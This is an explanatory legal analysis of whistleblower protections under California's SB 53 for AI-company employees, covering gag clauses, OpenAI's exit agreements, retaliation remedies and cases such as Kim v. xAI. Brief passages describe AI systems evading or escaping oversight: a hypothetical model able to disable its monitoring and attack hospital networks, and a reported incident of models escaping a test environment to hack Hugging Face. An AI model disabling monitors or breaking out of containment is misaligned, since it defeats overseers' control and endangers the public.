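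Companies elsewhere commonly publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. An AI developer would need to be careful because it may have few covered employees. If it announced receiving, between April and June, one anonymous report about biological testing, colleagues might guess who wrote it. Annual totals for all kinds of report would carry much less risk.

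### What the ratings can show about SB 53

Neither rating measures compliance with the Act, and a company could do well on both while breaking it. FLI's rating has no item for monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or notices of employees' rights. A company that promised a single update after 80 days could earn FLI's full marks for giving feedback within three months, although the Act would have required two updates by then. The company could also publish that promise and reach AIWI's Level 1.

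Conversely, a developer could comply fully with SB 53 yet score close to 0 with FLI and get no further than Level 0 with AIWI. This would happen if it ran an excellent anonymous channel, sent every update on time and briefed its directors each quarter, but kept its policy private and ignored FLI's survey. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their policies.

AIWI's Level 1 is the more useful of the two for checking a company's promises, because anyone can then compare the wording with the Act. Checking what the company does would require figures that neither organisation has been able to obtain, such as how many anonymous reports arrived in a year and how many monthly updates went out on time. The companies would supply these figures themselves, but an employee who had waited three months for an update would know that a claim of sending every update on time was false.

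## Can a nondisclosure agreement still silence an employee?

A nondisclosure agreement bars an employee from sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars her from criticising the company, even if she reveals nothing confidential. SB 53 stops frontier developers from using either agreement to block a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does little for someone who wants to speak publicly, which was the issue in the best-known dispute over these contracts.

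### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

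Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He could criticise OpenAI in public, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its confidential information.

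OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024, telling former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning it also stopped the company from criticising the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees, so some may have remained bound.

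Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo then reported on documents leaked to Vox showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. The signatures show that the terms had passed through the company's leadership, but they don't prove that Altman knew about them, because executives sign many documents without reading them closely.

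The secrecy clause also outlasted the ban on criticism in at least one case. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee recounts being released from the non-disparagement agreement but still feeling bound not to admit that it had existed. The employee asked human resources for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. Others may have stayed quiet because they never asked, which makes it hard for outsiders to know how many people the agreements affected.

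### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's agreements to the SEC, the US financial regulator. Their letter to the agency's chair, dated 1 July 2024, asked it to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their law firm describes four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

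- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former staff about their right to report. Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive clauses, how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it.

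OpenAI insisted that it had never meant its policy to bar disclosures to regulators, as Transformer noted. The SEC is not known to have announced an outcome, so the four violations remain allegations. The alleged consent requirement is probably the most serious for safety reports, because an employee who needs the company's permission to warn the government must first identify herself to the company.

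### What SB 53 forbids

Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or that retaliates against her for making one. Signing such a contract and enforcing it are therefore separate violations, and a developer that puts a forbidden clause into a new contract breaks the law even if it never enforces the clause.

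A clause can keep people quiet without any lawsuit. OpenAI said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity, but employees had to decide whether to sign before they could know that. A law that punished only enforcement would have let OpenAI keep the threat in its contracts as long as nobody tested it.

The next paragraph of the statute, § 1107.1(b), is narrower. It bars developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by § 1102.5, the general whistleblower law. It therefore covers reports of tax fraud or illegal pollution as well as AI risks, but it does not mention enforcing such contracts.

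Much depends on how "prevents" is interpreted. A flat ban on talking to the Attorney General clearly prevents a report, and so does a clause requiring the company's consent, at least until the company gives it. A clause that makes the employee notify the company after she reports is harder to classify, because it may frighten her without stopping her from reporting. The SEC's rule is broader than a ban on preventing reports, because it forbids any action to "impede" one.

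An employee who reads an agreement forbidding disclosure to "any third party" would naturally think it covers the Attorney General, and the Legislature told courts to construe the Act liberally. A company could argue that the agreement doesn't prevent protected reports, since everyone should understand that the law overrides it, but for these reasons the argument isn't very convincing. A developer can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that exempts protected reports.

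Suppose a developer today offered the safety researcher from the earlier examples OpenAI's 2024 terms on her last day at work. A lifelong ban on criticism with no exception for reports to the authorities would probably violate § 1107.1(a) as soon as the parties signed it. But if the developer added an exception for protected reports, SB 53 would allow the rest. The researcher would still have to choose between her equity and her freedom to criticise the company in public, as Kokotajlo did.

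The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade staff to discuss a military project with state officials, the developer could argue that the contract overrides an employee's right to tell California's Attorney General about it. The employee might still be able to report to a federal authority, since a ban on telling state officials would not necessarily cover that.

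### Does the law change old agreements?

SB 53's ban on enforcing a forbidden contract makes no exception for contracts signed before the Act took effect on 1 January 2026, although the Act does not declare any existing contract void. If the safety researcher signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2023 and makes a protected report to the Attorney General in 2026, the company would break SB 53 by suing her over the report, even though signing the agreement did not break the Act.

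It is less clear what happens to the rest of her agreement. Read literally, the Act forbids a developer to enforce any "contract" that prevents protected reports, which could mean the whole document. The company would then have no contractual claim against an employee who sold its source code to a competitor, just because the agreement had no exception for reports to the Attorney General. A court would probably avoid this result by applying Section 1599 of California's Civil Code, under which a contract with both lawful and unlawful objects is void only as to the unlawful ones. The old agreement would most likely remain enforceable except against protected reports.

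Old contracts are a greater obstacle when a report concerns some other law. If the researcher reports securities fraud that has nothing to do with AI risk, § 1107.1(a) does not apply, and § 1107.1(b) covers only the signing of new contracts. She would have to rely on § 1102.5, which forbids employers to enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" against such reports but doesn't mention contracts. She could argue that the agreement puts a company policy into effect, and she could cite § 3513 of the Civil Code, under which private agreements cannot override a law made for a public reason. These are good arguments, but she might have to be sued before she can make them.

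### Are former employees covered?

The Act's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees. This omission is important because people often speak up after they leave, and exit agreements mainly restrict what former employees may say.

The date of signing may matter. If the researcher signs a forbidden exit agreement while she is still an employee, the violation is fairly clear, because the company has entered into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting. If she signs a week after leaving, the company can argue that she was no longer an employee. It can make the same argument if she signs nothing on leaving but reports a year later, and the company sues her under the nondisclosure agreement she accepted when she joined.

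Her best reply is that banning these clauses in exit agreements would achieve little if a company could enforce them once the employee left. She could also cite *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal discrimination law to include former employees. California courts don't have to follow that reading for a California statute, but the reasoning is similar, since an employer could otherwise punish people for complaints once they had left.

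The company could answer that legislators explicitly include former employees when they want to cover them, as the EU's Whistleblowing Directive does. The EU appendix to OpenAI's whistleblowing policy accordingly protects former employees and job applicants. No court is known to have ruled on the question under SB 53. An employee who plans to resign over a danger would therefore be safer reporting it before she leaves.

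### Other laws that limit these contracts

Several older laws restrict gag clauses in any industry:

- **Section 1102.5(a) of the Labor Code** forbids employers to make, adopt or enforce a policy that prevents any employee from making the reports of lawbreaking that the section protects. It makes an exception for policies that protect trade secrets.
- **Section 12964.5 of the Government Code**, which California expanded through the Silenced No More Act of 2021, limits what employers can put in separation agreements. They may not stop departing employees from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", a phrase that includes any conduct an employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section allows employers to keep protecting trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve such acts.
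- **The SEC's Rule 21F-17**, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts. The rule gives individuals no right to sue, as LexBlog points out, so an employee depends on the SEC to act.
- **The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016** gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity is in § 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they lose the right to some damages.

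These laws fill some of the gaps in SB 53. The product manager from the earlier example, who discovered a false transparency report, is not a covered employee, and his company might argue that the evidence contains trade secrets. The federal immunity would protect him from a trade-secret claim if he sent the evidence to the Attorney General in confidence. It wouldn't clearly protect him from a breach-of-contract claim, because the text mentions liability only under trade-secret law. A self-employed red-teamer could also use the immunity, although SB 53 doesn't protect her.

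None of the four helps much when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law. Section 1107.1 does, and it has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee can give the Attorney General technical details that her warning depends on.

The SEC still enforces its rule, but the fines can be small. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements signed by 148 former employees. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calls this a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. The agreements let former employees take part in SEC investigations but required them to give up any whistleblower reward. The complaint against OpenAI alleged a similar waiver. SB 53 would probably not forbid such a waiver, because an employee who loses a reward can still report.

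### Which disclosures can a contract still block?

The table applies when the person reporting is a current covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company is creating a catastrophic risk or violating SB 53.

| She tells | Can the company enforce a confidentiality clause? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A superior | No | Whether a need-to-know rule can stop her from giving details to a manager who is not on the project |
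| The California Attorney General | No | Whether she may attach company documents; whether a secret federal contract overrides her right |
| A federal agency | No, if it is "a federal authority" | Which agencies count when no law has been broken |
| A member of Congress | Probably not, if she testifies to a committee about lawbreaking; otherwise unclear | Whether Congress is "a federal authority"; whether a private conversation with a member counts |
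| A journalist | Usually yes | Whether a violation of SB 53 is an "unlawful act in the workplace", which a separation agreement could not hide |
| The public | Usually yes, if she reveals confidential information | The same question; also whether a non-disparagement clause can stop her from giving only her opinion |

Taking documents may cause more disputes than talking about them. The Act protects an employee who discloses "information", but it does not specify whether she may copy files as proof. OpenAI's policy treats taking company documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". The exception is sensible, but an employee would have to judge for herself how many files the law lets her take. She would run less risk by describing the documents to the Attorney General and saying where to find them.

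The last two rows also depend on what the researcher signed. An ordinary nondisclosure agreement would not stop her from writing that she thinks her former employer is reckless, as long as she revealed no confidential details, but a non-disparagement agreement might. SB 53 does not protect her for publishing either the article or confidential details.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

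OpenAI's current policy goes further than SB 53 by letting all personnel report to outside authorities, including Congress. But it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

Its EU appendix shows how another legal system handles the press. In the EU, the law may protect an employee who goes to the media or a civil society group if:

- she reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
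- she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or
- she reasonably believes that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

SB 53 gives California employees no matching right.

One answer in the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies describes a similar position, that confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosure but not reports to regulators. This is a weak promise because the law now requires roughly the same thing for the reports it protects. It is harder to establish whether each employee's contract contains the exception. An employee might never read the company's whistleblowing policy, and if her agreement forbids all disclosure, she could reasonably think that the document she signed takes priority.

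Anthropic gave up more of its power to restrict public criticism. In 2024, after the reports about OpenAI, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. The company had never tied the terms to vested equity. He also said that people who had already signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

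Anthropic was less candid in the announcement about the agreements' secrecy. It said some earlier agreements were "unclear" on whether people could mention them, but a former employee replied that his explicitly forbade it. Anthropic then acknowledged that it might have used confidential agreements and said everyone was now free to disclose them. It also released the former employee from his whole agreement. Its general promise covered only safety concerns, however, and it said it would keep honouring mutual agreements.

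In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, a non-disparagement clause in any agreement Anthropic offered would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This would help an employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's safety record in a newspaper, which SB 53 does not protect. She would still have to keep confidential information out of the article.

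### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company may enforce a non-disparagement clause years after an employee leaves, as Meta did with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. She signed a separation agreement containing such a clause when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused senior executives of misconduct. Meta disputed her account and began arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

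Wynn-Williams's agreement with Meta reportedly set damages at $50,000 for each material breach. If an arbitrator treated each of 20 interviews as a material breach, she would owe $1 million. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Meta was pushing Wynn-Williams towards financial ruin. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had not yet had to pay anything under it.

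SB 53 would have given her almost no protection, because she worked on public policy, her allegations did not concern catastrophic risks from AI models, and she made them to the general public. California's current limits on separation agreements took effect in 2022, almost five years after she signed. She testified before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, while the order was in place, so the clause didn't keep her allegations from lawmakers.

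For AI employees, the case mainly shows the financial risk of speaking publicly. A researcher with a similar clause might eventually win, but she would first have to pay for a lawyer and risk large damages. If her contract required arbitration, an arbitrator might decide whether SB 53 protected her, although bills in Congress would limit arbitration clauses for AI whistleblowers.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

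AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trained its latest model, and thieves could use details of the security system to steal the model's weights. Secrecy can also protect the public. A researcher who tested whether a model could help build biological weapons, and published the full results to prove it was dangerous, might give useful instructions to people who want to build them.

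The Legislature accepted this reasoning elsewhere in SB 53. Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The case for keeping secrets from the government is weaker. The Attorney General must weigh these risks before passing on a covered employee's report, and competitors cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. Officials can still leak documents, and hackers can break into state computers. But if a company could invoke secrecy to stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General, the state would have to rely on the company's own account of the danger.

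The case for enforcing a nondisclosure agreement is much stronger when an employee wants to publish information, because nobody can take back a secret once it is online. But this justifies protecting only particular information, not every fact about a company's safety practices. A researcher could reveal that her employer had skipped a promised test without explaining how to make a pathogen, yet a broad nondisclosure agreement would prohibit both disclosures.

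Non-disparagement clauses need a different defence, since employees can criticise a company without revealing its secrets. Defenders argue that these clauses are standard in severance agreements and that employees receive money in return. A company may also be unable to answer a bitter former employee without risking a lawsuit or revealing private details about colleagues. These arguments are somewhat persuasive when employees can refuse a few weeks' extra pay and keep everything they have already earned. They are much less persuasive when refusal threatens most of a family's wealth, as it did for Kokotajlo. They also don't justify keeping the clause itself secret, which prevents the public from knowing that a former employee may have been paid to stay silent.

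## What can an employee do who is punished for reporting?

An employee whose company punishes her for a protected report can sue, ask a court for an order protecting her while the case runs, or complain to the state Labor Commissioner. The rules of proof favour her more than in most employment cases. What she can recover depends on whether she reported a violation or only a danger.

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer builds the software that monitors its AI agents. On 1 June she warns through the anonymous internal channel that a new model can switch this monitoring off and could attack hospital networks after release. The company has followed its framework and broken no law. On 13 July it dismisses her, citing two deadlines that she did miss.

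### What each side has to prove

The engineer must first show that § 1107.1 protected her report. We assume here that she is a covered employee, that she had reasonable cause for her belief, and that a court would treat the channel she used as protected.

Under § 1107.1(g), the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that retaliation for her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal.

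If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons". AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* explains this standard as a high probability that something is true. Courts don't attach percentages to these standards, but if a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her over the deadlines alone, that would probably not be enough.

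The California Legislature took this scheme almost word for word from § 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which governs claims under the general whistleblower law. Courts will therefore probably follow the California Supreme Court's unanimous reading of § 1102.6 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022).

Wallen Lawson stocked PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He alleged that his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later PPG dismissed Lawson, who had been missing sales targets and had failed to meet the goals of a performance plan.

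A federal trial court threw out Lawson's whistleblower claim against PPG before trial. It applied a three-step test from discrimination law, which required Lawson to show that PPG's stated reason for firing him was a pretext, and found his evidence too weak. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. An employee can win even when legitimate reasons also contributed to the firing, so he doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false. A federal appeals court had asked only which test applied, so the California Supreme Court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

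Under the older test, the engineer's missed deadlines could have ended her case. Since the ruling, she can admit that they played a part and argue that her report did too. In its 2022 note *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc., 12 Cal. 5th 703 (2022)*, the law firm Proskauer expects employers to find it harder to win both before and at trial.

The company's best evidence would be a record from before 1 June, such as a written warning in April. The company would also have a stronger case if it had dismissed other engineers for missing similar deadlines. If her colleagues missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs, the company would struggle to meet the higher standard.

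### Did the company know who reported?

Kruger's opinion confirms that an employee must still prove that her employer intended to retaliate. The better an anonymous channel hides her identity, the harder this is to prove, because a company can hardly have dismissed her for a report it didn't know she wrote.

An employee who reported anonymously should easily be able to prove that she wrote the report if the company uses a case platform, since she can log in with her case number and password. It is much harder to prove that her manager knew she wrote it. She might find an email in which he guesses who wrote the report, or show that he began to exclude her from meetings soon after investigators questioned the team. Once she sues, she can demand relevant company records, but she may have to decide whether to sue before she has seen them.

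According to a guide by the employment lawyer Kyle Smith (2026), since 2024 California's general whistleblower law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone soon after protected activity, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption, so an employee who reported only a danger may have to rely on the six-week gap between her report and her punishment as ordinary evidence of retaliation.

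The engineer could have avoided some of these problems by also sending her warning to her manager under her own name. That would have created a dated record of what the company knew, and a manager is clearly a protected recipient. But she would have given up her anonymity while she could still be fired. As a compromise, she could have reported anonymously at first and identified herself in writing if her treatment changed.

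### What she can recover

Section 1107.1 provides for attorney's fees and injunctions but does not mention damages, and lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover them. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and fees, while the Institute for Law & AI expects whistleblowers to be entitled to damages as well.

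The narrower reading goes too far for reports of violations, because section 1102.5 also protects those reports, and Kruger notes that an employee injured by retaliation under that section may sue for damages. Whether an employee who reported only a danger can recover damages is an open question. The engineer's best argument is that section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those available under all other state laws. California courts have long awarded damages to employees whose dismissal violates a fundamental public policy, and a statute protecting warnings of mass death may well express such a policy.

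| | She reported a danger but no violation | She also reported a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Damages** | Not mentioned in § 1107.1; unsettled | Yes, under § 1102.5 |
| **Attorney's fees** | The court may award them if she wins | The court may award them if she wins |
| **Temporary injunction** | Yes, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated | Yes, on the same test |
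| **Injunction during an appeal** | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| **Civil penalty of up to $10,000** | Not mentioned in § 1107.1 | Yes, under § 1102.5 |

If an employee also has reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the law, she therefore has good reason to include the violation in her report. If the company had promised in its framework that its monitoring would withstand tampering, the engineer could have cited that promise.

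An injunction may be the employee's most valuable remedy, because a lawsuit can take years. A court could order the company to reinstate her or stop other retaliation before deciding the case. When considering a temporary order, the judge must take into account whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal often suspends a court order in California, but § 1107.1(i) keeps this one in force, so the company could not avoid complying simply by appealing. It could still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, though the two sides would no doubt argue about whether the conduct was unrelated.

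She can also complain to the Labor Commissioner. Smith gives the deadline for retaliation complaints under the general law as one year.

### Why lawsuits may deter more than the penalty

An employer that violates § 1102.5 is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee who suffered the retaliation (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). The Labor Commissioner must consider how serious the violation was when assessing the penalty.

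SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply to misleading the public about a danger but not to retaliating against the employee who reported it, for which the maximum penalty is $10,000.

Neither sum is large for these companies. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a fine of this size will not deter such a company, but suggests that a retaliation suit might.

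A suit could cost the company far more. Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year and expected $1 million in shares over the next 12 months. If she lost all of this through the dismissal and a court awarded her one year's losses, she would receive $1.4 million, or 140 times the maximum penalty. The company might also have to pay both sides' lawyers. Its managers would have to explain their decision under oath, and the public might learn about the danger she reported.

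Smith says the right, in effect since 2021, to recover legal fees under § 1102.5 has made many good claims financially worth pursuing. But the engineer can recover fees only after winning, and until then still needs savings or a lawyer willing to wait. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that a whistleblower is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

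The threat of lawsuits could plausibly deter retaliation, but this argument rests on incentives, not on evidence about AI companies. It is weakest for reports that allege only danger, because the right to damages is uncertain in those cases.

### Employment at will and unvested shares

Most private employees in California work "at will", which means that the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, though not for a reason that the law forbids. At-will employment makes retaliation easier to hide, because a company can remove the engineer in a reorganisation without first building a case against her. If she then proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show that it would have dismissed her anyway, which is harder without a documented reason.

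Many AI employees worry more about losing shares than salary. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened equity that employees had already earned, and dismissal usually ends the vesting of shares they would have earned by staying. A skilled engineer might find another well-paid job within weeks, which would reduce her claim for lost salary, but her new employer may not replace the shares.

After Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) reported an estimate that nearly 600 employees had each made more than $100 million from their stock options, and that thousands more had made over $1 million. Few employees would risk this much wealth for the chance of a court award years later. People who have already sold their shares may feel freer to speak.

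The Public Press points out that SB 53 doesn't mention equity clawbacks. It also reads § 1107.2, which says that a fall in the value of equity is not "damage to or loss of property", as preventing whistleblowers from suing over a drop in share value. This seems to be a misreading, because the whistleblower chapter uses those words only to define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The section therefore mainly stops people from counting a stock market loss towards the $1 billion threshold, and doesn't address the pay a dismissed employee can claim. If the company cancelled the engineer's shares because of her report, that would be a strong example of retaliation.

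### If her contract requires arbitration

Many employment contracts require employees to arbitrate disputes, and SB 53 does not mention arbitration. The Act's ban on contracts that prevent reports probably doesn't help an employee who wants to sue in court, because an arbitration clause still lets her report and only limits where she can bring a claim. The Legislature may not have been able to do much about this, since the Federal Arbitration Act generally makes such clauses enforceable and overrides state laws that single them out.

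Arbitration should not change what each side has to prove, although the company might argue otherwise because § 1107.1(g) refers to "a civil action". In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that employees who arbitrate claims under certain protective statutes must keep the remedies they would have in court. The employee could also ask a judge for a temporary injunction if waiting for the arbitrator would make the eventual award useless.

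An employee whose claim goes to arbitration would lose a jury, most of her right to appeal and much of the publicity that makes a lawsuit damaging to the company. Other employees would also lose out, because even if an arbitrator decided that an engineer who monitors AI agents is a covered employee, the decision would not bind any court and her colleagues might never hear of it.

### Can the state act on her warning?

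Reinstating the engineer would not make the model safer. She might take her warning to the Attorney General to get the risk addressed, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

A recent lawsuit suggests that the Attorney General has some power under other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack in July, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every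 major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

Nuisance law could in principle apply to a dangerous activity that breaks no AI-specific rule. But Bonta sued after an attack, and the engineer would be asking him to act on a prediction. He would also need staff who could judge whether her prediction was sound.

The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline refers calls to the appropriate authority for review, but it is unclear which authority that would be when a danger breaks no law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invites anyone with information about AI cybersecurity incidents or risks to use the department's general online reporting page. The hotline may be safer because its confidentiality rule may not cover reports made through that page.

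The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had earlier suggested a designated government hotline or office for AI disclosures. California instead added these reports to a hotline that serves every industry. Attorney General Bonta's office has sought an AI expert, and in September he called AI developers "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*.

The Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports, seems to have started slowly. Gray and Noveroske wrote in an undated note that it had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. It has since gained some expertise, as Michael Chen, who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, now works there.

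That report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, says that under the Act the state trusts companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify their claims. It argues that early choices, including how California sorts incoming information about incidents, will shape the system for years, and that the state must strengthen its ability to evaluate models. A more critical paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

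Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will demand detailed risk assessments from companies, so that less depends on individual employees. They believe SB 53 already gives the office this power. The text doesn't clearly support this, because it requires the office to set up ways of receiving reports and summaries but doesn't direct it to decide what companies must assess.

On 18 November, Governor Newsom's new expert panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous AI system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If the Legislature agreed, officials who believed a warning like the engineer's could act on it directly, without first finding a violation. The panel also wants to protect contractors and former employees, but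 the published list of its main proposals does not include an increase in the $10,000 penalty.

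## Have employees used or tested the protections?

News and web searches up to mid-October 2026 found no case of an employee using §§ 1107 to 1107.2, whether in a lawsuit, a complaint to the Labor Commissioner, a report to the Attorney General or an internal report. Such searches would miss most uses of the law, because outsiders don't normally see anonymous internal reports and journalists may not notice a retaliation claim filed in court.

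Three disputes that became public in 2026 come close to testing the protections. In each, someone at a frontier developer raised a safety concern and then lost or left their job. The table compares these disputes with the conditions in § 1107.1.

| | Devin Kim, xAI | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | xAI fired him in September 2025; he sued in June 2026 | OpenAI fired her in January 2026 | He resigned in September 2026 |
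| Covered employee? | Probably, from July 2025 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Danger of the kind SB 53 covers? | Biological weapons, yes; racial bias, no | No | Possibly, but he described a future danger |
| Told someone the Act lists? | Yes, his superiors | Unclear | Not in his public posts |
| Punished while SB 53 was in force? | No | OpenAI denies that her concerns were the reason | No |

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

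The nearest thing to a test is a lawsuit under the older whistleblower law, which Kim, an engineer, filed against xAI and its owner SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives his side. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and began pressing for more safety work that December. He warned several times that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable help with bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risks, and he moved to the safety team full-time after Grok praised Hitler on X.

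In August Kim sent xAI's legal department a report on racial discrimination in the model, and on 12 September he briefed Elon Musk. Three days later his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. According to the complaint, Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing.

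xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, and no ruling is publicly known. Much of Kim's account can be checked, because it gives dates and names a witness. xAI may question how neutral that witness is, since the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, named Kim its president shortly before he sued.

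xAI fired Kim two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so he relies on § 1102.5 and related state laws. They are an awkward fit for a warning about danger. To present his weapons warnings as reports of lawbreaking, his lawyers cite a federal ban on teaching someone to make a weapon, which applies only if the teacher knows that the person intends a violent crime. They also cite a California statute on AI whose wording is closer to a statement of principle than a prohibition. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking the law, but an employee who gave the same warnings today could rely on § 1107.1 and wouldn't have to find a law that fits.

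Even so, Kim might not have won under SB 53. He was probably a covered employee only after he joined the safety team. Some of his complaints were that safety work lacked resources, and a company could argue that asking for resources does not disclose a danger. The project that Ba called a failure seems to have been the study of Grok's racial and political bias, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Under § 1107.1, Kim would have to show that his warnings about weapons also contributed to his dismissal.

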